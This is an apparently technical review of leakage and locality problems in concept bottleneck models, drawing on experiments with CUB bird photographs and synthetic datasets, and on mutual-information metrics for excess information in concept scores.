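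Such a surplus may exist in bird models. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained simple classifiers to identify a bird's species from a joint model's concept scores. When the joint model had trained on concept labels shared by all photographs of a species, rounding the scores lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 68.5%. Eight bits can distinguish 200 species, so 112 concepts are more than enough even after rounding. When the joint model had trained on separate labels for each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. The best classifier given the human labels for each photograph reached 37.5%. Those labels come from one annotator per image and contain many errors, so part of the gap may arise because the detectors are more consistent than the annotators.

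Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues made a version of their clusters in which points with label 0 lie where the two concept values overlap, while points with label 1 are easy to classify. Uncertainty about the concept is then the best clue to the label. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 52% with hard ones. They then ran the concept predictor repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off, rounded the scores each time and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95% on the overlapping clusters but still gave only 50% on parity. By the definitions used earlier, the recovered uncertainty is leakage, because it carries information about the label that the true concept does not.

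Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest that developers treat the gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concepts need replacing or refining. In their example, customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" predict sales no better than chance. Refining them to "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the prediction perfect.

### Predicting hard concepts in sequence

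In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) kept hard concepts and tried to recover the lost accuracy. They attributed the loss to two problems: the concepts may not contain everything relevant to the label, and the usual concept predictor doesn't account for correlations between concepts.

Their basic hard model trains its head on the true concepts. At test time, it uses the concept probabilities to draw many complete sets of 0s and 1s, rather than rounding each probability. The head predicts a label for each set and the model averages the predictions, so uncertainty about a concept still affects the result. But the head never receives a soft score in training, so it can't learn a code hidden in one.

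Drawing each concept separately can produce impossible sets. Suppose that an animal has either fur or scales, and the predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the sets will then have both and another quarter neither. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction depends on the input and on the values already drawn:

p(c₁, …, c_K | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

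If the model has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to 0.

An intervention must be able to change both earlier and later concepts in the sequence. To allow this, the model fixes the corrected concept at its true value, draws the others as usual, and weights each resulting set of concepts by the probability that the model would have drawn the true value in that set. If a user confirms that the animal has scales, sets with fur get a weight of 0, even though the model draws fur before scales.

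The researchers tested the method on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital label is a warning score from 0 to 15, and the 22 concepts are findings, such as "severe fever", that the researchers derived from vital signs. In both datasets the concepts contain all the relevant information, so only the concept predictor limits accuracy. The concept columns give the share of cases in which every concept was right, a much stricter measure than ordinary concept accuracy.

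| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts drawn separately | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
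| Hard, concepts drawn in sequence | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The basic hard model's label accuracy is 1.4 percentage points lower than the best soft model's on the hospital data and 3.2 points lower on the bird data. Predicting in sequence raises the hard model's accuracy above the best soft model's on the hospital data and narrows the gap to 1 point on the bird data.

The large differences in concept accuracy on the bird data are less convincing as evidence about leakage. The independent soft model and the basic hard model train their concept predictors on the same objective, which doesn't include label error, yet the soft model gets all concepts right 48% of the time and the hard model 68%. On the hospital data the two are equal. The hard bird models had a larger head and trained for at least 150 passes over the data, against 60 for the soft ones, which probably explains much of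 the difference. All photographs of a species share the same concept labels in this dataset, so a model that predicts concepts in sequence may score well by recognising the species and reproducing its whole list.

The intervention results are clearer. As the researchers supplied more true concepts, the hard models and the independent soft model improved, and the sequential hard predictor did best on both datasets. The soft models with sequential or joint training quickly got worse. They made mistakes even with every true concept, because the corrections had erased the information their heads relied on.

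The method is slow because it predicts concepts one at a time. By the researchers' approximate timings, training on the birds took about 4.6 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sequence with a single joint distribution over all the logits, which captures how strongly each pair of concepts is correlated. Confirming that a bird is mainly yellow immediately raises the probability that its crown is yellow. The head still receives only hard values. This version is fast enough to train jointly, but joint training again lets the label error adjust the concept predictor.

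### A side channel for what the concepts lack

To deal with missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no units z that have no concept labels. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E_z[p(y | c, z)],

where E_z is the average over values of z drawn from the network's predictions for x. The first term trains the concept predictions on the concept labels. The second trains the head and the side channel on the label, using the true concepts c. This differs from the unlabelled unit in the three-number experiment, where the label error could also change the named units' scores. Here the head already has the true concepts during training, so z is useful only for what they leave out.

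A user can also switch the side channel off. A small additional network estimates z from the concepts alone, and the head uses this estimate in place of the values taken from the input. Comparing the two modes shows how much the model depends on information outside its concepts. The researchers express this as a completeness score,

I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. It is 1 for a complete concept set and 0 for a set that is irrelevant to the label.

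They tested the side channel by training models on only some of the concepts. The hard model matched the label accuracy of a soft joint model when the side channel was on, but fell back to the accuracy of a hard model built without one when it was switched off. So the side channel carried roughly the same information that the soft model was leaking through its named units.

Sun and colleagues object that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The results support only the objection about interpretability. On the hospital data, interventions worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On the birds, they were weaker when the model had only one or two groups of related concepts, but quickly caught up as the number of groups grew. But the units in z have no names, so a user who leaves the channel on can't tell what that part of the prediction is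 based on. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage too, but argues that some leakage is worth accepting when concepts are missing.

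## Bird photographs: correct concept labels predicted from the wrong evidence

Limiting how much information a concept score carries does not control which part of the image the score comes from. In the standard collection of bird photographs, a concept unit is likely to rely on the wrong part of the image because of how researchers prepared the labels.

### One list of concepts for each species

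The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. For each image, one online worker who was not a bird expert marked which of 312 attributes the bird had. The worker also rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite).

These annotations are noisy. For example, Koh and colleagues note that some workers call a belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

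Voting removes many individual mistakes, but a photograph's labels no longer depend on what it shows. A crow with its beak hidden has the same beak labels as a crow in profile. Males and females of a species share the same plumage labels even when they look different. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a network that recognises the species could get all 112 concepts right without using any evidence from the wing.

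The original bird models got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, and for a concept with that ratio, a network that always answers "absent" has an error of only 10%. Their models did clearly better than that, but their accuracy may be suspiciously high, because the species-wide labels don't always match the individual images. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original annotations for each image and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% when counting only the answers that workers rated as definite.

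A network that predicted exactly what the workers reported would therefore have an error of about 18%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a much lower error is possible only if the network predicts traits that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. Some of the 18% comes from workers' mistakes, which a good detector would not repeat, so a network that uses only visible evidence could reach an accuracy somewhat higher than 82%. But no detector can see the colour of a hidden leg, and a network that is 97% correct is almost certainly predicting the traits of many hidden parts correctly.

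### Saliency maps

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for direct signs of this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a unit's score. The simplest kind measures how quickly the score changes when a pixel changes. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, adds up these rates of change along a path from a baseline image (here random noise) to the real photograph.

The "wing pattern" concept has separate units for solid, spotted and striped wings. The average of their three saliency maps covered the whole bird, in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", three saliency methods all failed to highlight the leg. The models had predicted the concepts correctly in all of these images. Independent training didn't help because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a model can still predict them by recognising the species.

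The researchers doubted this evidence, writing that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped to study concept bottleneck models. They also showed individual examples rather than a count. Saralajew and colleagues describe a later benchmark by Huang and colleagues that checked whether the peak of each concept's map fell near the right body part. Most concepts failed this check in all eight networks tested. The benchmark provides the missing count, but it still relies on maps.

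### Changing the image and measuring the score

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine its value. A unit respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its score. If g_j(x) is the soft score for concept j in image x, their three measures are as follows, each averaged over the concepts:

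- **Locality leakage** is the largest value of |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)| over all possible images x′ that are identical to x inside the local region. Despite its name, it does not measure information about the label.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference in score between x and another real image with the same true value for concept j.
- **Locality masking** is the change in score when a patch covers part of the image. The patch covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

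The first experiment used artificial images with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so a triangle on the left did not help predict the shape on the right. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Yet an algorithm that searched for the most damaging changes outside a concept's local region could move that concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks.

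This shows that a network can violate locality even when the data contain no shortcut. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because neural networks are generally vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes and the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. Locality intervention avoids such strange images, but two birds with red wings can differ in how clearly the wing shows, and the test would also count a resulting difference in score against the network.

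Masking is the most informative test for the birds. Raman and colleagues blacked out every pixel within 30% of the image's width from the centre of a body part, except pixels closer to another part. They also masked images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using boxes around objects such as bowls and spoons. They tested concept embedding models too, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. They report masking results for the artificial shapes as well, although they call the test redundant there.

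| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when an unrelated region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

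In the bird photographs, covering an unrelated part of the bird changed a concept's score almost as much as covering the right part, by an average of 0.107 compared with 0.113. With a perfect detector, covering an unrelated part would change the score by 0. An average as low as 0.113 for the right part could come from a good detector, because covering a part should only change the scores of concepts that are present. Covering a white tail, for example, should lower the "white tail" score but leave the "red tail" score at 0. If a tenth of the concepts were present, the average change for a perfect detector would be only 0.1.

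Averages might still hide some units that rely on the correct body part, so the researchers looked separately at tail colour and tail shape, using only predictions with at least 75% confidence. Even the largest masks did not change these predictions much. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the tail is hidden in some training photographs. If the label is "white tail" and no tail is visible, the network can only match the label by using something else, such as the colour of the chest.

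The paper recommends concept embedding models as a partial remedy because their locality leakage on the shapes was 0.72, compared with 1.00 for the ordinary network. The masking results don't support this advice. On the shapes, the ordinary network distinguished relevant from irrelevant regions far better than the embedding model, and on the birds the embedding model hardly responded to any mask. Longer training made locality leakage worse. Penalising large weights or training on deliberately altered images did not bring it below about 0.5, even when they lowered accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced locality intervention on all three datasets.

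Another option is to use a network whose features each depend on a small square patch of the image, as Saralajew and colleagues did. The accuracy with which a classifier could identify species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the workers' own annotations. Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore comes from evidence spread across the image. But with species-wide labels, the small-patch network still used the head as evidence for body, wing and tail concepts, presumably because a patch of the head often identifies the species.

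### Correlated concepts

A network can predict concepts about a bird's tail from its head because bird traits occur together. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of those concepts, it did so even after they removed the whole head.

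Majority voting strengthens such correlations. The 112 yes-or-no concepts could combine in 2^112 ways, but the labels contain at most 200 combinations, one for each species. A few visible traits can therefore determine most of the rest.

Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well this can work. Suppose that s other concept values each predict the target concept with an error of at most α, and that each occurs in at least a share β of the images. Their theorem puts the error of a predictor that uses only these clues at no more than

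α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and present in 30% of images, the bound on the error rate is 0.02 + 0.7^10, or about 5%. A "white tail" unit could therefore be about 95% accurate without using the tail.

To detect this in real data, Heidemann and colleagues split the test photographs for each pair of concepts into dependent samples, where the bird has both traits or neither, and independent samples, where it has exactly one. A unit that really detects its own concept should be equally accurate on both. Accuracy was lower on the independent samples for strongly correlated pairs, such as yellow belly and yellow underparts.

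They then used computer-generated images of two to four solid shapes to control the correlation directly, and tested the networks on images without the added correlation. One correlated pair was the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The network's accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but its accuracy on the icosphere began to drop at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. The problem did not show up on an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data.

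When the two shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. A detector that responded only to the torus would get about the same icosphere accuracy. It would be right whenever the two shapes were both present or both absent, which happens 44% of the time if each image contains two, three or four different shapes chosen at random from the six.

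When two concepts have identical labels, training does not determine which shape each unit should detect. The network seems to learn the easier one, although in some pairs both units ended up partly wrong. Accuracy can also fall on concepts outside the pair. When cubes and cones always occurred together, the cube unit failed and accuracy on cylinders dropped to 80.7%. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the cube and cylinder units had relied on shared features.

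Heidemann and colleagues also gave more weight to errors on images with only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method requires such images, so for the birds, some species must have one trait without the other. Real concept sets also contain many correlated pairs at once.

### New backgrounds

An experiment by Koh and colleagues seems to favour concept labels. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. For training, they randomly assigned each species one type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grassy plains.

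The standard network, which had no concept training, misidentified 62.7% of the birds. The joint and independent concept bottleneck models both misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential model 49.6%. The bottleneck models probably did better because each concept belongs to at least ten species and so appeared against many types of background. The background was therefore a poor clue to any one concept, although it was a good clue to the species.

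So concept labels can make a network rely less on evidence that is correlated with the label but not with the concepts. The test doesn't show that a wing unit uses the wing, because the pasted bird was complete and the unit could still predict the wing concept from the head. The background also still had some effect on the concept units. Their error was about 7%, roughly twice their error on the original photographs, although pasted birds may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to make a network more robust.

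### Errors in the human labels

Without majority voting, the labels would be closer to what each image shows but contain more mistakes. Some workers marked body and tail traits when only the bird's head was visible. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped a share of the concept labels in the bird data to test how much such mistakes matter.

| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Label accuracy after correcting every concept |
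|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy is a poor predictor of the collapse in label accuracy because most concepts are rare. If 10% of birds have a trait and 40% of the labels for that trait are flipped, 6% of the photographs are correctly marked "present" and 36% are wrongly marked "present", so only one in seven "present" labels is right. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all among the 23%.

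The last column shows that even with every concept corrected, the model trained on the noisiest labels got only 53.1% of species right, so its head had also learned the wrong relationships between concepts and species. Label accuracy fell less on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, from 86.5% to 41.9% at the highest noise level.

A majority vote over the roughly 59 photographs of each species would cancel most random label flips, but not mistakes that many workers share, such as consistently confusing red with rufous.

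Changes to training help to varying degrees. Park and colleagues used a method that favours network weights whose error stays low when they change slightly. It raised label accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that replacing the usual concept error with one based on preference optimization made label accuracy much less sensitive to random flips. Neither method adds evidence about a part that the photograph doesn't show.

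People also make mistakes when they correct a model. In their intervention experiments, Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never misjudge a concept, and they took the corrections for visible parts from the species-wide list. Park and colleagues found that a model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few wrong corrections, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected new bird annotations in which people could express how unsure they were. Concept bottleneck models handled these uncertain answers badly, and worse than concept embedding models did.

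### Letting people inspect what a concept refers to

In all these cases, the concept's name does not reveal what the unit responds to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that lets people see what each concept prediction is based on. The network predicts concepts by comparing parts of the image with a fixed set of example images, called prototypes.

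The network first divides the image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face, and blacks out everything else. For each part x_i, it computes a similarity to every prototype and converts these into weights q(j | x_i) that add up to 1. Each prototype j also has a probability π_{j,l} for each concept l, so the prediction for the part is

p(concept l | x_i) = Σ_j q(j | x_i) · π_{j,l}.

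The network rounds these predictions to 0 or 1 before passing them to the head.

A person can inspect the whole set as a table, with each prototype's image next to its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means that some part of the image resembles one of those two. Halfway through training, the network replaces each learned prototype with the most similar image part from the training data. It also recomputes the prototype's internal representation from that image, so the prototype can't contain information that its image lacks.

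The researchers tested whether people could use the table to repair a model. They trained the model on pairs of coloured digits after relabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. As a result, some prototypes' images contradicted their concepts. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no comparable table to edit.

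This reduced accuracy only slightly. On the digits and birds, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model (63.4% against 63.6% for bird species). On faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. Using more prototypes improves accuracy but gives people more to check.

The bird result does not show that the method prevents predictions from the wrong evidence. For CUB, the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so the network can still use the head to predict the tail. They used 350 prototypes for 200 species and compared images using features from a network already trained on species labels. A prototype could therefore work much like an example of a species with that species' list of concepts attached.

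Even with separate parts, the table shows which images the network compares but not which features make them similar. Two hair prototypes might match because of their colour, texture or lighting. Comparing several prototypes for the same concept helps, because features that vary among them probably matter less. Colamonaco and colleagues apply this reasoning to "brown hair", whose prototypes have different hairstyles.

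## Synthetic datasets: measuring excess information in concept scores

Annotators' mistakes make it hard to measure leakage using bird photographs. With synthetic data, researchers choose the concept values and generate each input from them, so the concept labels are correct unless someone adds errors.

### How leakage appears in a histogram

Parisini and colleagues start with a task that has two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 0 only when both concepts are absent. They trained three models and plotted how often the unit for the first concept output each score between 0 and 1.

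A hard model trains its concept detector on concept labels alone. Most of its scores were near 0 or 1, like the true concept, apart from a peak near 0.5 for inputs the model was unsure about. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with the task label and the other concept. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores looked more like that of the task label than that of the concept, and the scores predicted both the task label and the other concept very well.

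The hard model and the λ = 1 model had practically the same concept accuracy, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them. AUC, which also reflects how the scores rank the examples, did separate the two models, but it wasn't sensitive enough in more complex tasks. As expected, the hard model's label accuracy rose with each corrected concept, and the models that leaked more responded worse to these interventions.

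### Two leakage scores

Judging histograms by eye is impractical with dozens of concepts, so Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Both compare the mutual information in the learned scores with the mutual information in the true concepts. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a concept's score carries about the label:

CTL_i = I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two concept scores carry about each other:

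ICL_ij = I(Ĉ_i; Ĉ_j) − I(C_i; C_j).

Averaging over all concepts, or all pairs, gives one figure for a whole model. Dividing by an entropy such as H(Y) turns bits into a share of the total uncertainty, which helps when comparing tasks.

In the coin-flip table, the true concept carried 0 bits about the label and the score carried 1 bit, so the CTL is 1 − 0 = 1. That is the maximum, because the label has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

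The task with two concepts shows how the two kinds of leakage are connected. Suppose the concepts are independent fair coin flips. The label is then 1 in three out of four cases, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Each true concept carries 0.31 bits about the label, because the label is always 1 when the concept is present and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is absent. If each score reveals both its own concept and the label, it carries the full 0.81 bits, so the CTL is 0.5 bits for each concept.

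But the two scores are now also related to each other. When the first concept is absent, the label equals the second concept, so the first unit's score reveals the second concept. The true concepts share no information, but the two scores share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1 bit. A unit that leaks the label will often leak other concepts too, because the label depends on them.

Parisini and colleagues found that CTL was the main reason models became hard to interpret, and that ICL was usually a secondary cause. They suggest that ICL may help a network compensate for its mistakes. If the wing unit also carries information about the tail, the head can still use that information when the tail unit is wrong.

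CTL can miss leakage in a poor detector, as in the earlier case of a unit that stored the wrong coin flip. Adding up the information in Ĉ and C in two different orders gives the identity

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ).

The left side is the CTL. On the right, I(Y; Ĉ | C) is the conditional measure of leakage. I(Y; C | Ĉ) is the information about Y that the true concept adds to the score, so it measures what the detector has lost. In the earlier case, both terms on the right are 1 bit, so they cancel.

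Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by definition, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose a concept and a label are independent coin flips, and a hard detector for the concept is right 90% of the time. If its answer equals the label whenever it is wrong, then its answer equals the label 60% of the time overall and carries about 0.03 bits of information about the label, while the true concept carries none. That is very little leakage, so a hard model is still a useful reference point.

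### Estimating the information from examples

True concepts and labels are categories, so computing I(C; Y) only requires counting how often each combination occurs. A soft score can take any value between 0 and 1, so perhaps no two inputs have the same score. Parisini and colleagues therefore use a nearest-neighbour estimator, with three neighbours, to check whether examples with similar scores also tend to have the same label.

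For each example i, such an estimator finds the distance to the third-nearest example with the same label. It then counts m_i, the number of examples with any label within that distance. If N_i of the N examples have the same label as example i, the mutual information in bits is roughly the average of

log₂[(3 / m_i) / (N_i / N)].

The fraction 3 / m_i is the share of close neighbours with the same label, and N_i / N is that label's share of the whole dataset. The exact formula uses a logarithm-like function that corrects for small counts.

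In a sample of 1,000 examples of the coin-flip task, we add a little noise so that no two scores are identical. Around a score of 0.6, every neighbour has the label 0, so the local share of that label is 1. Its overall share is 1/2, and the ratio of the two gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the unit encoded only the concept, half of the neighbours would have the other label, m_i would be about 6, and the estimate would be about 0.

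The method works for a single score but not for a whole concept layer. Three neighbours are 0.3% of 1,000 examples. If a single score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval that contains 0.3% of the examples is only 0.003 wide. With 100 such scores, all independent, a cube that contains 0.3% of the examples must cover 94% of the range of every score, so the "neighbours" are not similar.

Measuring each concept separately avoids this problem but can miss information that is split between units. Suppose one unit leaks an irrelevant bit, such as whether the background is bright. Another unit leaks the same bit when the label is 0 and the opposite bit when the label is 1. If the bit is a fair coin flip, neither unit carries any information about the label on its own, so both have a CTL of 0, but a head that receives both can compute the label exactly.

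*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates leakage from all the concepts at once. One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts, and another predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. The difference between their average log losses estimates I(Y; Ĉ | C).

The researchers tested this on data for which they had constructed the "predicted" concepts. Some input features determined the true concepts, and others supplied the leaked information. Moving features from the leaked group to the concept group should reduce leakage, and the estimates fell in nearly all settings. How steadily they fell depended on the classifier, the noise and the number of features. A method based on boosted decision trees was the most reliable.

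Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. The researchers attribute this to noise and limitations of the implementation. The method allows negative estimates because a classifier's log error is only an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. A classifier with more inputs can have a larger error than one with fewer if it is further from the best possible classifier for its inputs.

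### Equal concept accuracy, different leakage

To find out whether their scores detect a real problem, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the results of interventions. They replaced every concept score with its true value and measured the accuracy of the model's head. They then subtracted this from the accuracy of a separate head of the same kind that had trained on the true concepts:

S_int = (accuracy of a head trained on true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head on true concepts).

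This is the intervention penalty, which excludes errors that the same kind of head would make even if trained on perfect concepts. For a successfully trained hard model, the penalty is 0 by construction.

The experiments used three synthetic datasets. TabularToy is a table of numbers similar to the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues, dSprites contains images of flat shapes, and 3dshapes contains images of coloured solids in a room. For each dataset, the experiments compared models that predicted the concepts about equally well but leaked different amounts of excess information.

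The clearest pair comes from 3dshapes, where both models predicted every concept correctly. The penalty was 0 for the model with λ = 0.1 and 0.674 for the model with λ = 0.01. This means that, with the true concept values as input, the λ = 0.01 model's head was 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on those values. The same thing happened in the coin-flip table when 0.6 became 1, and the 3dshapes result shows that it can also happen in a trained network.

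Parisini and colleagues found that, across models, CTL and ICL strongly predicted how well interventions worked. Interventions are a cruder test because they don't show which concept leaks. They also take a lot of computation when there are many concepts, and they can improve accuracy even in a leaky model, as may have happened with the knee X-rays.

Interventions can give poor results even without leakage, contrary to Parisini and colleagues' claim that poor results always mean leakage has occurred. For example, if a unit always outputs the opposite of its concept, the head can learn to reverse that output. Setting the unit to the concept's true value will then push the head toward the wrong prediction, although the unit carries no extra information.

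The main existing alternative was the oracle impurity score (OIS). For each pair of concepts, it trains a small network to predict true concept j from the score of concept i, and measures the AUC, π_ij(Ĉ). It does the same starting from the true concept i, which gives π_ij(C). With k concepts, the overall score is

OIS = (2/k) · √( Σ_ij [π_ij(Ĉ) − π_ij(C)]² ).

The gap between chance and perfect prediction is 0.5 in AUC, so the factor of 2/k keeps the OIS between 0 and 1.

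The label does not appear in this formula. In the coin-flip table, the unit predicts its only concept perfectly, so its OIS is 0, although its CTL is 1. Parisini and colleagues also found that hard models had a fairly high OIS. Some of that may be genuine, because a hard detector's mistakes can depend on other concepts. A more serious problem is that the OIS varies a lot between evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks. As a result, the differences in OIS between models with different amounts of leakage were usually not significant.

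The niche impurity score (NIS) measures how well a group of units predicts a concept outside that group, so it could in principle detect information split between units. It was very high for hard models too, and Parisini and colleagues doubt that it is a suitable measure of leakage.

### Weak supervision and the limits of raising λ

Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage to four features of a model's design: weak concept supervision, scores that can hold too much information, missing concepts, and a head that is too simple for the task.

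Weak supervision means a low λ. Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, partly because training always rewards some leakage, as with the knee X-rays. Leakage would persist even without that reward, because joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows, and the sequentially trained detectors in the digit parity test also leaked.

Very large values of λ also make training harder, because λ multiplies the concept error's contribution to each weight update. With λ = 1,000, a step size that suits the label error is far too large for the concept error, and training can become unstable. Making the steps a thousand times smaller fixes this, but the head then learns a thousand times more slowly, because only the label error adjusts it. A sensible λ is therefore one at which leakage has stopped falling and the network still learns the task.

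### Score format and missing concepts

The amount of extra information a concept score can carry also depends on its format. Hard scores can carry the least, soft scores and logits can carry more, and concept embeddings can carry the most.

In almost every comparison, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when they left out some of the concepts relevant to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues had found the same in the three-number experiment.

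*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in impurity scores for bird photographs. In a jointly trained soft model, the OIS multiplied by 100 was 4.7 with all concepts, 13.0 without a random half of them, and 16.3 without the half that best predicted the species.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect on leakage. The OIS of a hard, independently trained model rose by nearly as much, from 3.8 to 12.3 and 14.3. Training does not reward such a model for making up for a missing concept, so much of the increase must have another cause. The OIS may depend on which concepts are in the set.

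### A head that is too simple

A head that is too simple can cause leakage even when the concept set is complete. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label completely, but a linear head can't compute it from their true values. A linear head adds up weighted scores and compares the total with a cut-off, which gives the right answer for at most three of the four combinations. Joint training can get around this by changing the scores:

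| True concepts | Label | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum | Sum after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |

Every score rounds to the correct concept value. If the head outputs 1 whenever the sum is above 1.25, it gets every label right, because both units have shifted their scores toward the label. Each unit's CTL is 1 bit, since neither true concept carries any information about the label on its own.

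After the true values are inserted, the same cut-off gives the right label only for the top row, so accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. A linear head trained on the true concepts could reach 75%, so the intervention penalty is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The other 25 points of the drop come from the limits of linear heads.

In most of their comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the head was too simple for the relationship between the concepts and the label. Developers often use a linear head because people can read its weights and see how much each concept counts. But if the true relationship isn't linear, a linear head makes the units more likely to encode other things, and the weights no longer describe the named concepts.

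### Correcting a model with its own answers

CTL and ICL require the true value of every concept, which few datasets provide. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents synthetic benchmarks and uses one for a test that doesn't need true concept values.

The benchmark contains images of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines the probability of each type from features such as a round head, a closed mouth or pointed feet. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time. Knees also affect the type, but the images are so small that the detectors do no better than chance on that feature.

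The researchers trained models on several sets of concepts. One set contained all the concepts from the rule except elbows, with correct labels. With this set, replacing all the uncertain concepts with their true values raised an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Another set used labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. With that set, the same correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

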